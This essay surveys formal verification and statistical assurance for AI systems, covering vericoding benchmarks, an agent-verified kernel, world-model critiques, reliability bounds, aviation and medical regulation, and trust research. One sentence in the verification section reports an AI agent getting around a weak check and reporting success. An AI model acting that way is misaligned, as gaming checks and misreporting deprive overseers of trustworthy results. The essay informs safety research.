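Tegmark calls it *vericoding* when a person writes a formal specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested off-the-shelf language models on those that passed quality checks. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's errors after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust code, and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to construct more of the proof itself.

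Tegmark also cites a rise in success rate from 68% to 96% in one year on an easier task, in which the program already exists and the model only adds the hints that Dafny needs to verify it. The 96% includes every task solved by at least one of several models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model.

Those tasks mostly involve single functions. By October 2026, AI agents had helped verify a whole operating system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code on xv6, a small Unix-like kernel also used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, roughly 240 for each line of the kernel. The project took 102 days. A separate program, Rocq, checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

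The main theorem limits what the system may print on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors. This has to hold no matter how the processor cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The proof covers the bytes of the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall method and many of the intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents came to about three times the length of their paper. The theorem covers safety but not liveness, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it. They ran the kernel to confirm that it produces output. They have not yet proved that one program cannot leak data to another.

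If agents can repair proofs overnight, it could become practical to re-verify ordinary code after every change, even a large one, so engineers could update a verified program without losing its guarantee. Agents can also improve the verification tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built verified checkers for the output of automatic solvers, one of them as fast as the fastest unverified checker. These checkers prevent false results from being accepted when a solver has a bug, as some of the neural-network verifiers in VNN-COMP do.

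None of this helps if the specification is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports errors that remained after proof in security software written by AI agents. One encoder was correct for only one set of parameters. A routine for deriving encryption keys passed every check despite having values in the wrong order. A specification requiring only that both ends of a connection derive the same key would allow this mistake, because both ends would make it. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

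Human experts have had similar trouble. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) studied three distributed systems (systems in which several computers cooperate over a network) that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code around the protocols. The proofs had worked where they applied, and the errors were in what the developers had assumed. Ammann expects errors to concentrate there too as AI scales up proof, and the programme is funding ways for people to examine specifications and assumptions more closely.

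The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor on which the proof relies. A processor is easier to model accurately than a warehouse because people designed it and the model can follow a written standard.

### Verifying a world model while it learns

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange suggests a way to keep a world model accurate. An agent would learn the model from experience, while a verifier would keep checking how far the model can be trusted and whether the specification still holds.

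In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified, since the robot has too little experience there, and direct the robot to collect more data.

One form of safe policy improvement keeps every world model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better than the current one under all of them. Suppose the robot has driven the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift. At the 95% confidence level, that record is still consistent with meeting one on up to about one trip in seven. A model with that much traffic stays in the set, so the verifier rejects the shortcut until more trips rule that model out.

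When something entirely new happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a short program in a formal modelling language. A model checker would test the program against the specification and report inconsistencies, and the language model would revise it. The robot would then try a policy, collect more observations and repeat the process.

This is a research agenda without a working system. Delgrange notes that "all plausible models" methods need a lot of data and have worked mainly in small settings. Theorems now exist for agents with deep networks, but no practical algorithm yet uses the world model to choose actions with the same guarantee. The set of candidate models must also include the true one. If every candidate assumes that forklifts arrive at random, none will predict a forklift that comes only on the last Friday of the month, and the verifier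 may certify the shortcut after three weeks without a forklift.

### Whether anyone can write down the world

Some of the doubts come from people who work on verification. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind existing proofs about vehicles and robots: the designer knows where the relevant objects are, within some error; knows what every vehicle or person might decide to do; and has equations that predict the effects accurately enough. In the warehouse, a faulty distance estimate breaks the first assumption, a person climbing over a barrier may break the second, and oil on the floor breaks the third.

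They propose remedies for all three. Their program FOSSIL locates important objects in an image by comparing it with stored templates, then passes the positions to a safety monitor. The learner still receives the whole image. In the video game *Road Runner*, the monitor blocks moves that would bring the bird into contact with the coyote or a car, while the learner learns on its own to collect bird seed, which the safety rules don't mention. An extended version, FOSSIL⁺, learns the effects of its actions, and this produced far better constraints than assumptions made in advance.

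Fulton and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and the experiments do not prove that the template matching is reliable. Template matching is also easier in a game, which draws the coyote the same way every time, than in a warehouse, where people change their clothes. Guaranteed Safe AI faces the same perception problem, because even a perfect model of how the world changes needs a correct description of the world's current state.

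Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no such rules for the situations that matter. In Dickson's example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, programming errors account for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions.

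Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with complete rules, the simulation would need data on the body's initial state. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain in 2024 produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at that resolution would take a billion terabytes or more. For a chatbot, the modeller would also have to predict who will read an answer and what they will do with it.

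Defenders of the proposal reply that many useful guarantees are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine could compare each order with a list of forbidden sequences. Proving that it does this correctly wouldn't require simulating the human body, so Dickson's biological argument doesn't apply, though the check would let through a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. The argument does apply to Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs they could prove safe for humans.

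Dickson raises another objection, which also applies to the narrow check. A buyer who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser still has to establish that the proof describes the machine they have, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-resistant hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when someone interferes with it, but they list a formal theory of tamper detection among the unsolved problems. Ammann also treats the link between a proof and the actual system as an open question.

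### Bounds on what the model leaves out

Another reply is that a world model can be safe without being precise. Nobody needs to predict where a worker will walk if the robot is safe wherever the worker walks. The cost is caution, as with the robot that never moves because a person might appear anywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues would also carry the uncertainty about the model into the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model for *n* steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

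$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This formula accounts for errors in the model, but the resulting guarantee can be weak. At ten decisions a second, a ten-hour shift has 360,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe shift is only about 70%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about three in a billion. The real robot may do much better than the bound, since many errors in the model would be harmless. The proof doesn't supply ε, and engineers would need very good evidence to justify a figure that small.

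Defenders also appeal to ordinary engineering. Mechanical engineers calculate the risk that gears, springs and bearings will fail, using equations based partly on physics and partly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Dickson would call the second figure an estimate, not a guarantee, and it does come from counting bridges. Since Guaranteed Safe AI accepts bounds on probability, the two sides disagree less here than the word "guaranteed" suggests. They still disagree about whether anyone can justify a tight bound on the model's error when an intelligent adversary is looking for errors to exploit.

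An attack on computer memory called Rowhammer exploits such a gap. Designers treat a memory chip as a grid of bits that change only when a program writes to them, but a program can flip bits by reading neighbouring cells often enough. A proof about the program's logic can't prevent this, because the attack takes place in the electronics. Supporters of formal verification conclude that the proofs must extend down to the electronics. Omohundro would similarly require makers of self-driving cars to provide machine-checkable certificates covering every relevant level. But an attacker may always find a level below the lowest one in the model.

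The most basic level of a world model is physics. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel worries that a proof could lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are reliable enough within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. This seems reasonable, since a warehouse robot won't depend on quantum gravity, but it doesn't solve the problem of initial data. As they acknowledge, physics alone can't establish whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

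Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a safety proof has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to understand only one that works and can often try again after a failure. Even an AI system with an excellent internal model might not be able to express it in a form that people could audit.

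Proponents can still reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this only moves the problem around, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Explicit assumptions are useful for a robot in a closed warehouse, because runtime monitors can check them. For a chatbot with millions of users, it's much less clear what a monitor would measure.

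### Whether anyone can write down harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" has borderline cases on which people disagree, and that any formal definition needs an account of causation. Suppose a robot brings a patient's medicine late because it waited for people to clear the aisle. Whether it harmed the patient depends on what would have happened otherwise. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a bad outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. But if the robot did nothing, the medicine would never arrive, so this rule would permit almost any delay.

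Engineers can replace "harm" with something measurable, such as collisions per thousand trips, but a system may satisfy the measure and still do damage, as the robot vacuum cleaner did when it met its goal by dumping out dirt. They could instead try to learn what people want from their behaviour, but even unlimited data often fits several accounts of their preferences. For example, a worker who always walks around the robot may be afraid of it or may be heading for the other door. A rule against advice that the system itself *believes* to be harmful avoids some of these problems, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

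These difficulties affect the higher grades of specification, which try to cover everything people care about. They matter much less for a limited rule such as "nobody can log in without valid credentials". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work on AI security. It ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and gave preventing unauthorised data transfers as an example. Engineers can state a rule against copying a model's weights to another computer without defining harm, but a system could obey it and still do harm from the computer it is already on.

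## Statistical evidence in place of proof

A guarantee based on a world model requires an estimate of how often the model is wrong, which engineers can get only by observation. Some researchers would also evaluate the learned component by observation, measuring how often it fails and stating how much confidence the measurement deserves.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing methods can't provide a provable guarantee for a network in use. Most networks, like the distance estimator, lack a full specification to prove. Testers often borrow measures from ordinary software, such as the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, but these correlate only weakly with real faults. Failures are also so easy to find that a perfect network for a real-world task seems unlikely.

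Their argument about scale is partly out of date. They put the limit for methods that compute bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but verifiers have since settled some problems on the far larger VGG-16. Their point about the surroundings still holds, because a proof about a defined set of images doesn't show how often the camera will produce an image outside that set.

They therefore aim for a bound on the error rate,

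$$P(\mathrm{err} \le \varepsilon) > 1-\delta,$$

where 1 − δ is the confidence in the bound. The error rate counts each input in proportion to how often it occurs in use, so the same distance estimator can have different error rates in two warehouses.

### What failure-free tests establish

Suppose a robot makes *n* independent trips and has the same probability *p* of a collision on each. The chance of no collision at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

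$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trips without a collision, engineers can claim a collision rate of at most one in a thousand trips, the limit in the earlier world-model example. One collision would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 4,700 trips to make the same claim.

Civil aviation has a much stricter requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating it this way takes about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the requirement is not absurd. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

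Running many copies of a system at once speeds up testing, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also extrapolated from the rate at which debugging had improved six experimental programs. If the trends continued, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

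Prior knowledge could in principle shorten the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without failure should give the system a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of surviving another *t* hours. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only an even bet on another thousand. To expect a million hours after such a test, the observer must essentially have expected them beforehand. A good record for the development method adds little. If it has produced ten successes in ten projects, the same kind of calculation gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance.

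These results don't rule out all statistical claims. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second, but they add that few real-time systems are that slow.

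Faster computers have made long simulated tests more practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit. The level of dependability engineers can claim depends on the system and the evidence, and a rate of one collision per thousand warehouse trips is well within what they can demonstrate.

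### Sampling a model and calibrating a network

*Statistical model checking* replaces exhaustive search with random sampling. A program simulates many runs of a model, checks each against the specification and reports the share that pass. To estimate that share to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to simulate

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is about 18,400. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the method avoids state explosion, though simulating each run may take longer for a larger system. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs, and the result is still only about the model.

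*Conformal prediction* uses real data to put a margin of error around a network's answers, without any knowledge of the network's weights. Suppose engineers test a distance-estimating network on 99 photographs of people at known distances, none used in training, and the 95th smallest error is 12 centimetres. If the next photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 12 centimetres.

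A 95% margin is weak for a safety function. At ten pictures a second, the estimate could fall outside it once every two seconds on average. Engineers could require 99.9%, which takes at least 999 calibration pictures. The guarantee also holds only on average over all pictures. If a tenth of them come from the loading doors, the estimator could stay within its margin only 59% of the time there and 99% elsewhere, and still average 95%.

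### Bounding a monitored network

Bensalem and colleagues propose a two-step method that connects such component-level figures to the whole system. The first step analyses and tests the complete system against temporal-logic requirements, which contain statements such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", each with its own ε and δ. The second step examines the learned component in detail to establish these figures.

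The second step pairs the network with a runtime monitor that learns from examples. The monitor records the network's internal features for many known inputs, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new input whose features fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects one whose features fall in a box of mistakes. One statistical bound limits the error rate inside each box, and another bounds how often future inputs will land in boxes the monitor can judge confidently.

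Suppose 1,000 new pictures land in one box and the network gets them all right. The error rate in that box is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The pictures must be new because the original ones determined where the box went. There may be hundreds of boxes, and with 200 separate bounds at 95% confidence, up to ten could be expected to be wrong. To have 95% confidence that all 200 hold, each bound must rise from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

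Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving a combined bound to future work. They acknowledge that such a bound would be weaker than a deterministic guarantee, which they consider infeasible because the environment is uncertain. A single error rate may also be misleading if the network tends to fail when other components do. In that case, they recommend bounds for individual inputs.

### When the system keeps changing

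All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. An adaptive system can violate this assumption by changing its own behaviour, and the new behaviour can also expose it to new inputs, as when the planner takes its shortcut past the loading doors.

If the robot makes 300 trips a day, a day without collisions lets engineers bound the current planner's collision rate at 1%. A different planner runs the next day, so the count starts again. After ten days without collisions, engineers can bound the *average* rate of the ten old planners at 0.1%, but this does not bound the rate of the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with bug fixes. A bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and they see no remedy except another long period without failures. Butler and Finelli add that a failure rate that varies over time requires even more testing than a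 constant one.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that conformal prediction can still work after the mix of inputs changes if engineers give more weight to the kinds of calibration example that have become more common. In their experiment on aerofoil noise, ordinary 90% margins contained the true value too rarely after such a change, and weighting brought the rate back to about 90%. But engineers must know or estimate how the mix has changed, and weighting doesn't help if the network itself has changed.

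*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how the data or the network change. It adjusts the margin after every answer:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, α*ₜ* is the rate used to calculate the current margin, and err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α*ₜ*, which widens the next margin, while a success narrows it slightly. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.005, the actual miss rate over 10,000 pictures is guaranteed to be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. In tests on stock-market volatility and American election returns, the method kept its coverage close to 90%, while the coverage of a fixed method drifted.

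The robot would need to learn the true distance after each estimate, perhaps from a laser scanner. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so all the misses could fall in the few seconds after someone steps out from behind a shelf. Engineers could instead test every update before installing it, but the errors would accumulate as they do with classifier gates.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case starts with a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims until each is supported by a proof, a test or other evidence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends making the claims explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

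For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it hits someone standing in an aisle on at most one trip in a thousand. A proof shows that the guard stops the robot in time if the floor provides enough braking and the scanner detects the person soon enough. Engineers then test those two assumptions. If each holds on 6,000 trips without exception, they can be 95% confident, for each one, that it fails on at most 0.05% of trips. The collision rate is then at most 0.1%, the sum of the two bounds. The two 5% chances of error also add, so confidence in the combined claim is only 90%. Raising it to 95% takes about 7,400 trips without a failure.

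After a nightly update, engineers have to restart these tests only if the new planner takes the robot to places with different floors or lighting. Runtime monitors can check for such changes and for failures of the assumptions, which provides continuing evidence for the safety case.

Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that people usually combined different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They found that combining it rigorously increases confidence, but not dramatically. By 2011 they were putting more weight on the confidence attached to each claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to remove all doubt. Confidence in a proof is also hard to quantify because, as Littlewood and Strigini noted, nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

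### Approving systems that will change

Safety regulators have traditionally approved a finished product. Sifakis (2018) writes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* that standards for critical systems require engineers to establish trust at design time and allow no modification afterwards. Aircraft makers therefore stockpile enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. He argues that Tesla's monthly updates to its cars' software breach these rules.

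The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through *predetermined change control plans*, which Congress authorised in 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

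A company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might ask the FDA to approve a plan for retraining it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify which test data to use and what accuracy the new version must reach. If a version meets those criteria, the company can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours as well, would generally need a fresh review. Plans can include updates that install automatically and versions that differ between hospitals. The FDA is in effect approving a procedure for accepting updates, and the evidence for that procedure is mostly statistical.

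European aviation rules are less permissive. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the established software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code and back, which they can't do with a network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded with "learning assurance", which it described in March 2024 guidance. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model is robust and works on data it has not seen. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at the two highest levels of criticality for aircraft equipment.

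EASA also wants evidence that testing covers the full range of declared operating conditions. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing the conditions into cells and checking each one, but this becomes impractical when there are many conditions, just as it does when a network has many inputs.

In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed AI rules. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone-industry article, reports that the draft excludes systems that learn in operation and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

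In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists control over software versions as part of AI assurance and suggests asking applicants how they will detect changes in the data and declining performance after deployment. If the reported exclusion survives, an aircraft maker could use that monitoring to decide when to retrain a network on the ground, but the network could not learn in flight as the ones on NASA's F-15 did.

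## Models of trust and social identity between people and machines

Regulators who require monitoring after deployment accept that some evidence about a system's safety arrives only once people are using it. David Atkinson, who worked on autonomous systems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory before moving to the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, thought the stage after deployment mattered most. He gave two reasons in a 2014 interview, MIRI's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems*. First, autonomous systems have a nearly infinite number of possible states, so traditional verification can't support claims as strong as those it supports for simpler machines. Second, testing and proof deal only with behaviour "as designed", so they help engineers avoid errors but don't make the behaviour desirable.

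The first reason is weaker than it sounds because theorem proving and runtime guards can both avoid an exhaustive search of the system's states. The second is harder to answer because a proof can't show that its specification is right.

Atkinson proposed building well-founded trust during operation instead. People decide whether to rely on a machine, and evolution has given them a reasonably good mechanism for judging whom to trust. If engineers could reverse-engineer that mechanism and build machines that work with it ("two big ifs", he said), people could judge a machine in use much as they would a colleague.

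### Benevolence as a set of beliefs

*The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015), the final report on Atkinson's project for the US Air Force, uses a standard definition of trust from organisational psychology. To trust someone is to be willing to be vulnerable to their actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them.

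He concentrated on benevolence because of rescue work. People in a fire may refuse to cooperate with a rescuer they don't trust, and part of what they seem to need is a belief that the rescuer means them well. Atkinson breaks this belief into four groups of simpler ones:

- *Goodwill*: the helper cares about my needs and isn't exploiting my dependence.
- *No hidden ill will*: the helper has no concealed wish to harm me, and I can believe what I see and hear.
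- *An intentional relationship*: the helper is inclined to act in my favour, intends to, and won't easily change course.
- *Competence*: the helper has the skill to do what I need.

Two other things strengthen the impression but are not enough to create it: similarity to the person who needs help, and acting against one's own interest, as a firefighter does by entering a burning building.

Psychologists have found that people credit a helper with less benevolence if they think the helper had to help. Most people assume that machines only follow their programming, though some studies suggest that they start to attribute choice to a machine whose behaviour is complex and somewhat unpredictable. If a robot is proven to always brake for people, it has no choice about braking, so on Atkinson's account the proof might make it seem less benevolent. Unpredictability could make it seem more benevolent,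 but would also undermine people's belief that it won't change course.

*Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) raises the more basic objection that benevolence arguably requires intention, which purely technological systems lack. John Lee and Katrina See's influential 2004 model of trust in automation therefore replaces benevolence with the machine's *purpose*. Atkinson can reply that he is studying what people believe about machines, and people can believe a robot has good intentions even if it has none. But that belief would then be false, and so a poor basis for well-founded trust.

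### From beliefs to requirements

Atkinson wanted engineers to be able to build to these beliefs, so he turned them into requirements. The belief in "no hidden ill will" leads to a chain of them:

1. The system provides information to its user.
2. It starts communication itself and volunteers information that is important to people.
3. It discloses any disposition that could harm a person's interests.
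4. It recognises when its behaviour could cause such harm.

He called these requirements formal, meaning complete by the standards of good engineering practice, though they were not written as formulas in logic. He stressed that the work was at an early stage.

The warehouse robot could easily meet the second requirement by announcing which aisle it is about to enter. The fourth requirement raises the same problems of modelling the world and defining harm that Guaranteed Safe AI faces. Atkinson acknowledged that the list would pose very hard problems for designers, and said that his project dealt with what a system must do, not how. So the trust approach doesn't avoid the problem of specification, even though that problem was one of his reasons for looking beyond proof.

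### What the experiments found

Atkinson and his colleague Micah Clark first surveyed specialists who develop autonomous systems or decide whether to use them, and received 31 valid responses. Each participant rated the importance of 28 qualities, such as "can achieve a desired result", and then chose between a human and a machine in six scenarios, including a taxi ride, an operation on a torn tendon and a chemical spill.

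The participants rated three qualities highest: not harming people, achieving the desired result, and failing harmlessly. None of these ratings correlated with their choices in any scenario. Atkinson suggests that the beliefs that guide people's decisions may not be the ones they notice when they introspect. That may be right, but the survey is too small to show it. With 31 people, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the survey could easily have missed moderate correlations.

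The positive findings about individual qualities are also weak. Atkinson lists nine significant correlations, but testing 28 qualities in six scenarios means 168 tests, and about eight of those would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. One quality, how easy it is to see what the machine is doing, correlated with more reliance in one scenario and less in another. The participants' estimates of risk and benefit correlated with their choices more consistently, in five of the six scenarios.

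The survey also included a standard questionnaire on how competent, caring and trustworthy the machines seemed. Those scores did not correlate with the choices in any scenario either. This was a crude test of perceived benevolence because participants rated all the machines together, but the survey had no closer measure.

A second experiment was meant to test directly whether people would cooperate more with a robot they thought was benevolent. Volunteers in the virtual world Second Life would look for a briefcase in a warehouse until an explosion and fire blocked the way back. Each would then meet either FireBot, which looked like firefighting equipment, or JanitorBot, a cleaning robot. The experimenters would tell some volunteers that the robot followed a fixed program and others that it could make many of its own choices. The trials were incomplete when the project ended in April 2015.

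Atkinson reports that the project also found it too difficult to measure the internal states of machines that correspond to trust-related beliefs. This was a serious gap, because without such measurements nobody can check whether the impression a machine gives is accurate.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Surveys of trust measure people's attitudes, and people can trust an unsafe machine. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) notes that researchers often fail to separate trust from trustworthiness.

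Atkinson and Clark (2013), in *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust*, describe interviews about Robonaut, NASA's robotic assistant for astronauts. The astronauts cited safety and predictability as the keys to their trust. According to the developers, however, dressing the robot in a spacesuit finally overcame the astronauts' distrust, although the suit made it no safer.

Atkinson and Clark want *calibrated* trust, which matches what the machine can do, and they require "honest" signals that reflect its real internal state. They warn that without these signals, trust-inducing behaviour becomes "dangerous and deceptive puppetry". Honest signals are possible in simple cases. For example, a warehouse robot that measures its braking at every routine stop could display its current stopping distance. To signal a learned planner's "intentions" honestly, engineers would need the measurements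 that Atkinson's project could not supply.

In the interview, Atkinson said that too much trust, rather than too little, seemed to be the biggest challenge in many applications. He also said that nobody knew whether a disaster victim would cooperate with a robot rescuer. Two years later, researchers at Georgia Tech tested a similar situation. In their study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went to the wrong room or drove in circles, and an experimenter told some volunteers that it had broken down. Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked one.

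R&D World reports that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it, and three left by the marked exit. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed its directions to a dark room blocked by furniture.

People seem to behave differently in ordinary conditions. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises research in which people start by assuming that automation is perfect and quickly lose trust after any error. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that time pressure led people to see the robot as an authority figure. If so, calibrating trust over months of normal operation may not protect people in a fire, which is a problem for a method that relies on experience during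 use.

### Over-reliance on AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose 1% of the routes that the warehouse planner proposes are unsafe. A supervisor who approves every route makes the right decision 99% of the time but stops none of the unsafe ones. An assurance case would be wrong to count this supervisor as a second layer of protection.

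*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested AI help on 122 questions that the AI system had passed to people because its confidence was low. When the system's answer was right, one form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, people got 24.6% right with the help and 19.3% without it, which is not a significant difference. The help didn't make people measurably less accurate in those cases, but the questions were hard and most people were wrong even without it. More worryingly, people who saw the system's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not, on the questions where the designers were relying on human judgement.

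*The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse on medical questions, and a study of product research in which users of an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer. It also describes people who hesitate to accept predictions from a model far more accurate than they are, so lowering everyone's trust would not solve the problem. In *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), developers of medical prediction tools recall clinicians who trusted a model unconditionally, even when the developers knew its predictions were wrong. This evidence is anecdotal, but the clinicians were experts in the field.

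### Putting social behaviour inside the model

Models of how people behave can contribute to a safety proof because people are part of the machine's environment, though trust can't replace proof if people trust unsafe machines. *FormIDEAble* (Lestingi, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that helps to evacuate a building. When the robot finds someone who has fallen and can't get up, it can ask a nearby survivor to help or call a first responder. The survivor may refuse, and there are few first responders.

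One approach uses *social identity theory* to estimate whether a survivor will agree to help. According to the theory, people tend to act on a group's values and expectations when their membership in it becomes salient. In an emergency, strangers may start to see themselves as one group of survivors and help one another. An earlier design, IDEA, also used this theory and chose the robot's actions with game theory, but it did not guarantee that help would arrive in time.

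FormIDEAble works in four steps:

1. A learned *identity predictor* takes observable cues about the survivor and the victim, such as demographic details or things they have said. It estimates the probability that the survivor has come to share an identity with the victim.
2. The software builds a model of the decision, in which the robot chooses its actions, people respond with certain probabilities, and time and costs accumulate. The technical name is a *priced timed Markov decision process*.
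3. A solver called UPPAAL Stratego looks for the cheapest strategy that meets the safety requirement.
4. The robot takes the action that the strategy favours and repeats the process at the next decision.

The third step is the optimisation problem

$$\min_{\sigma}\ \mathbb{E}_\sigma[\text{cost}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\sigma(\Diamond G \wedge \text{cost}\le B)\ \ge\ p.$$

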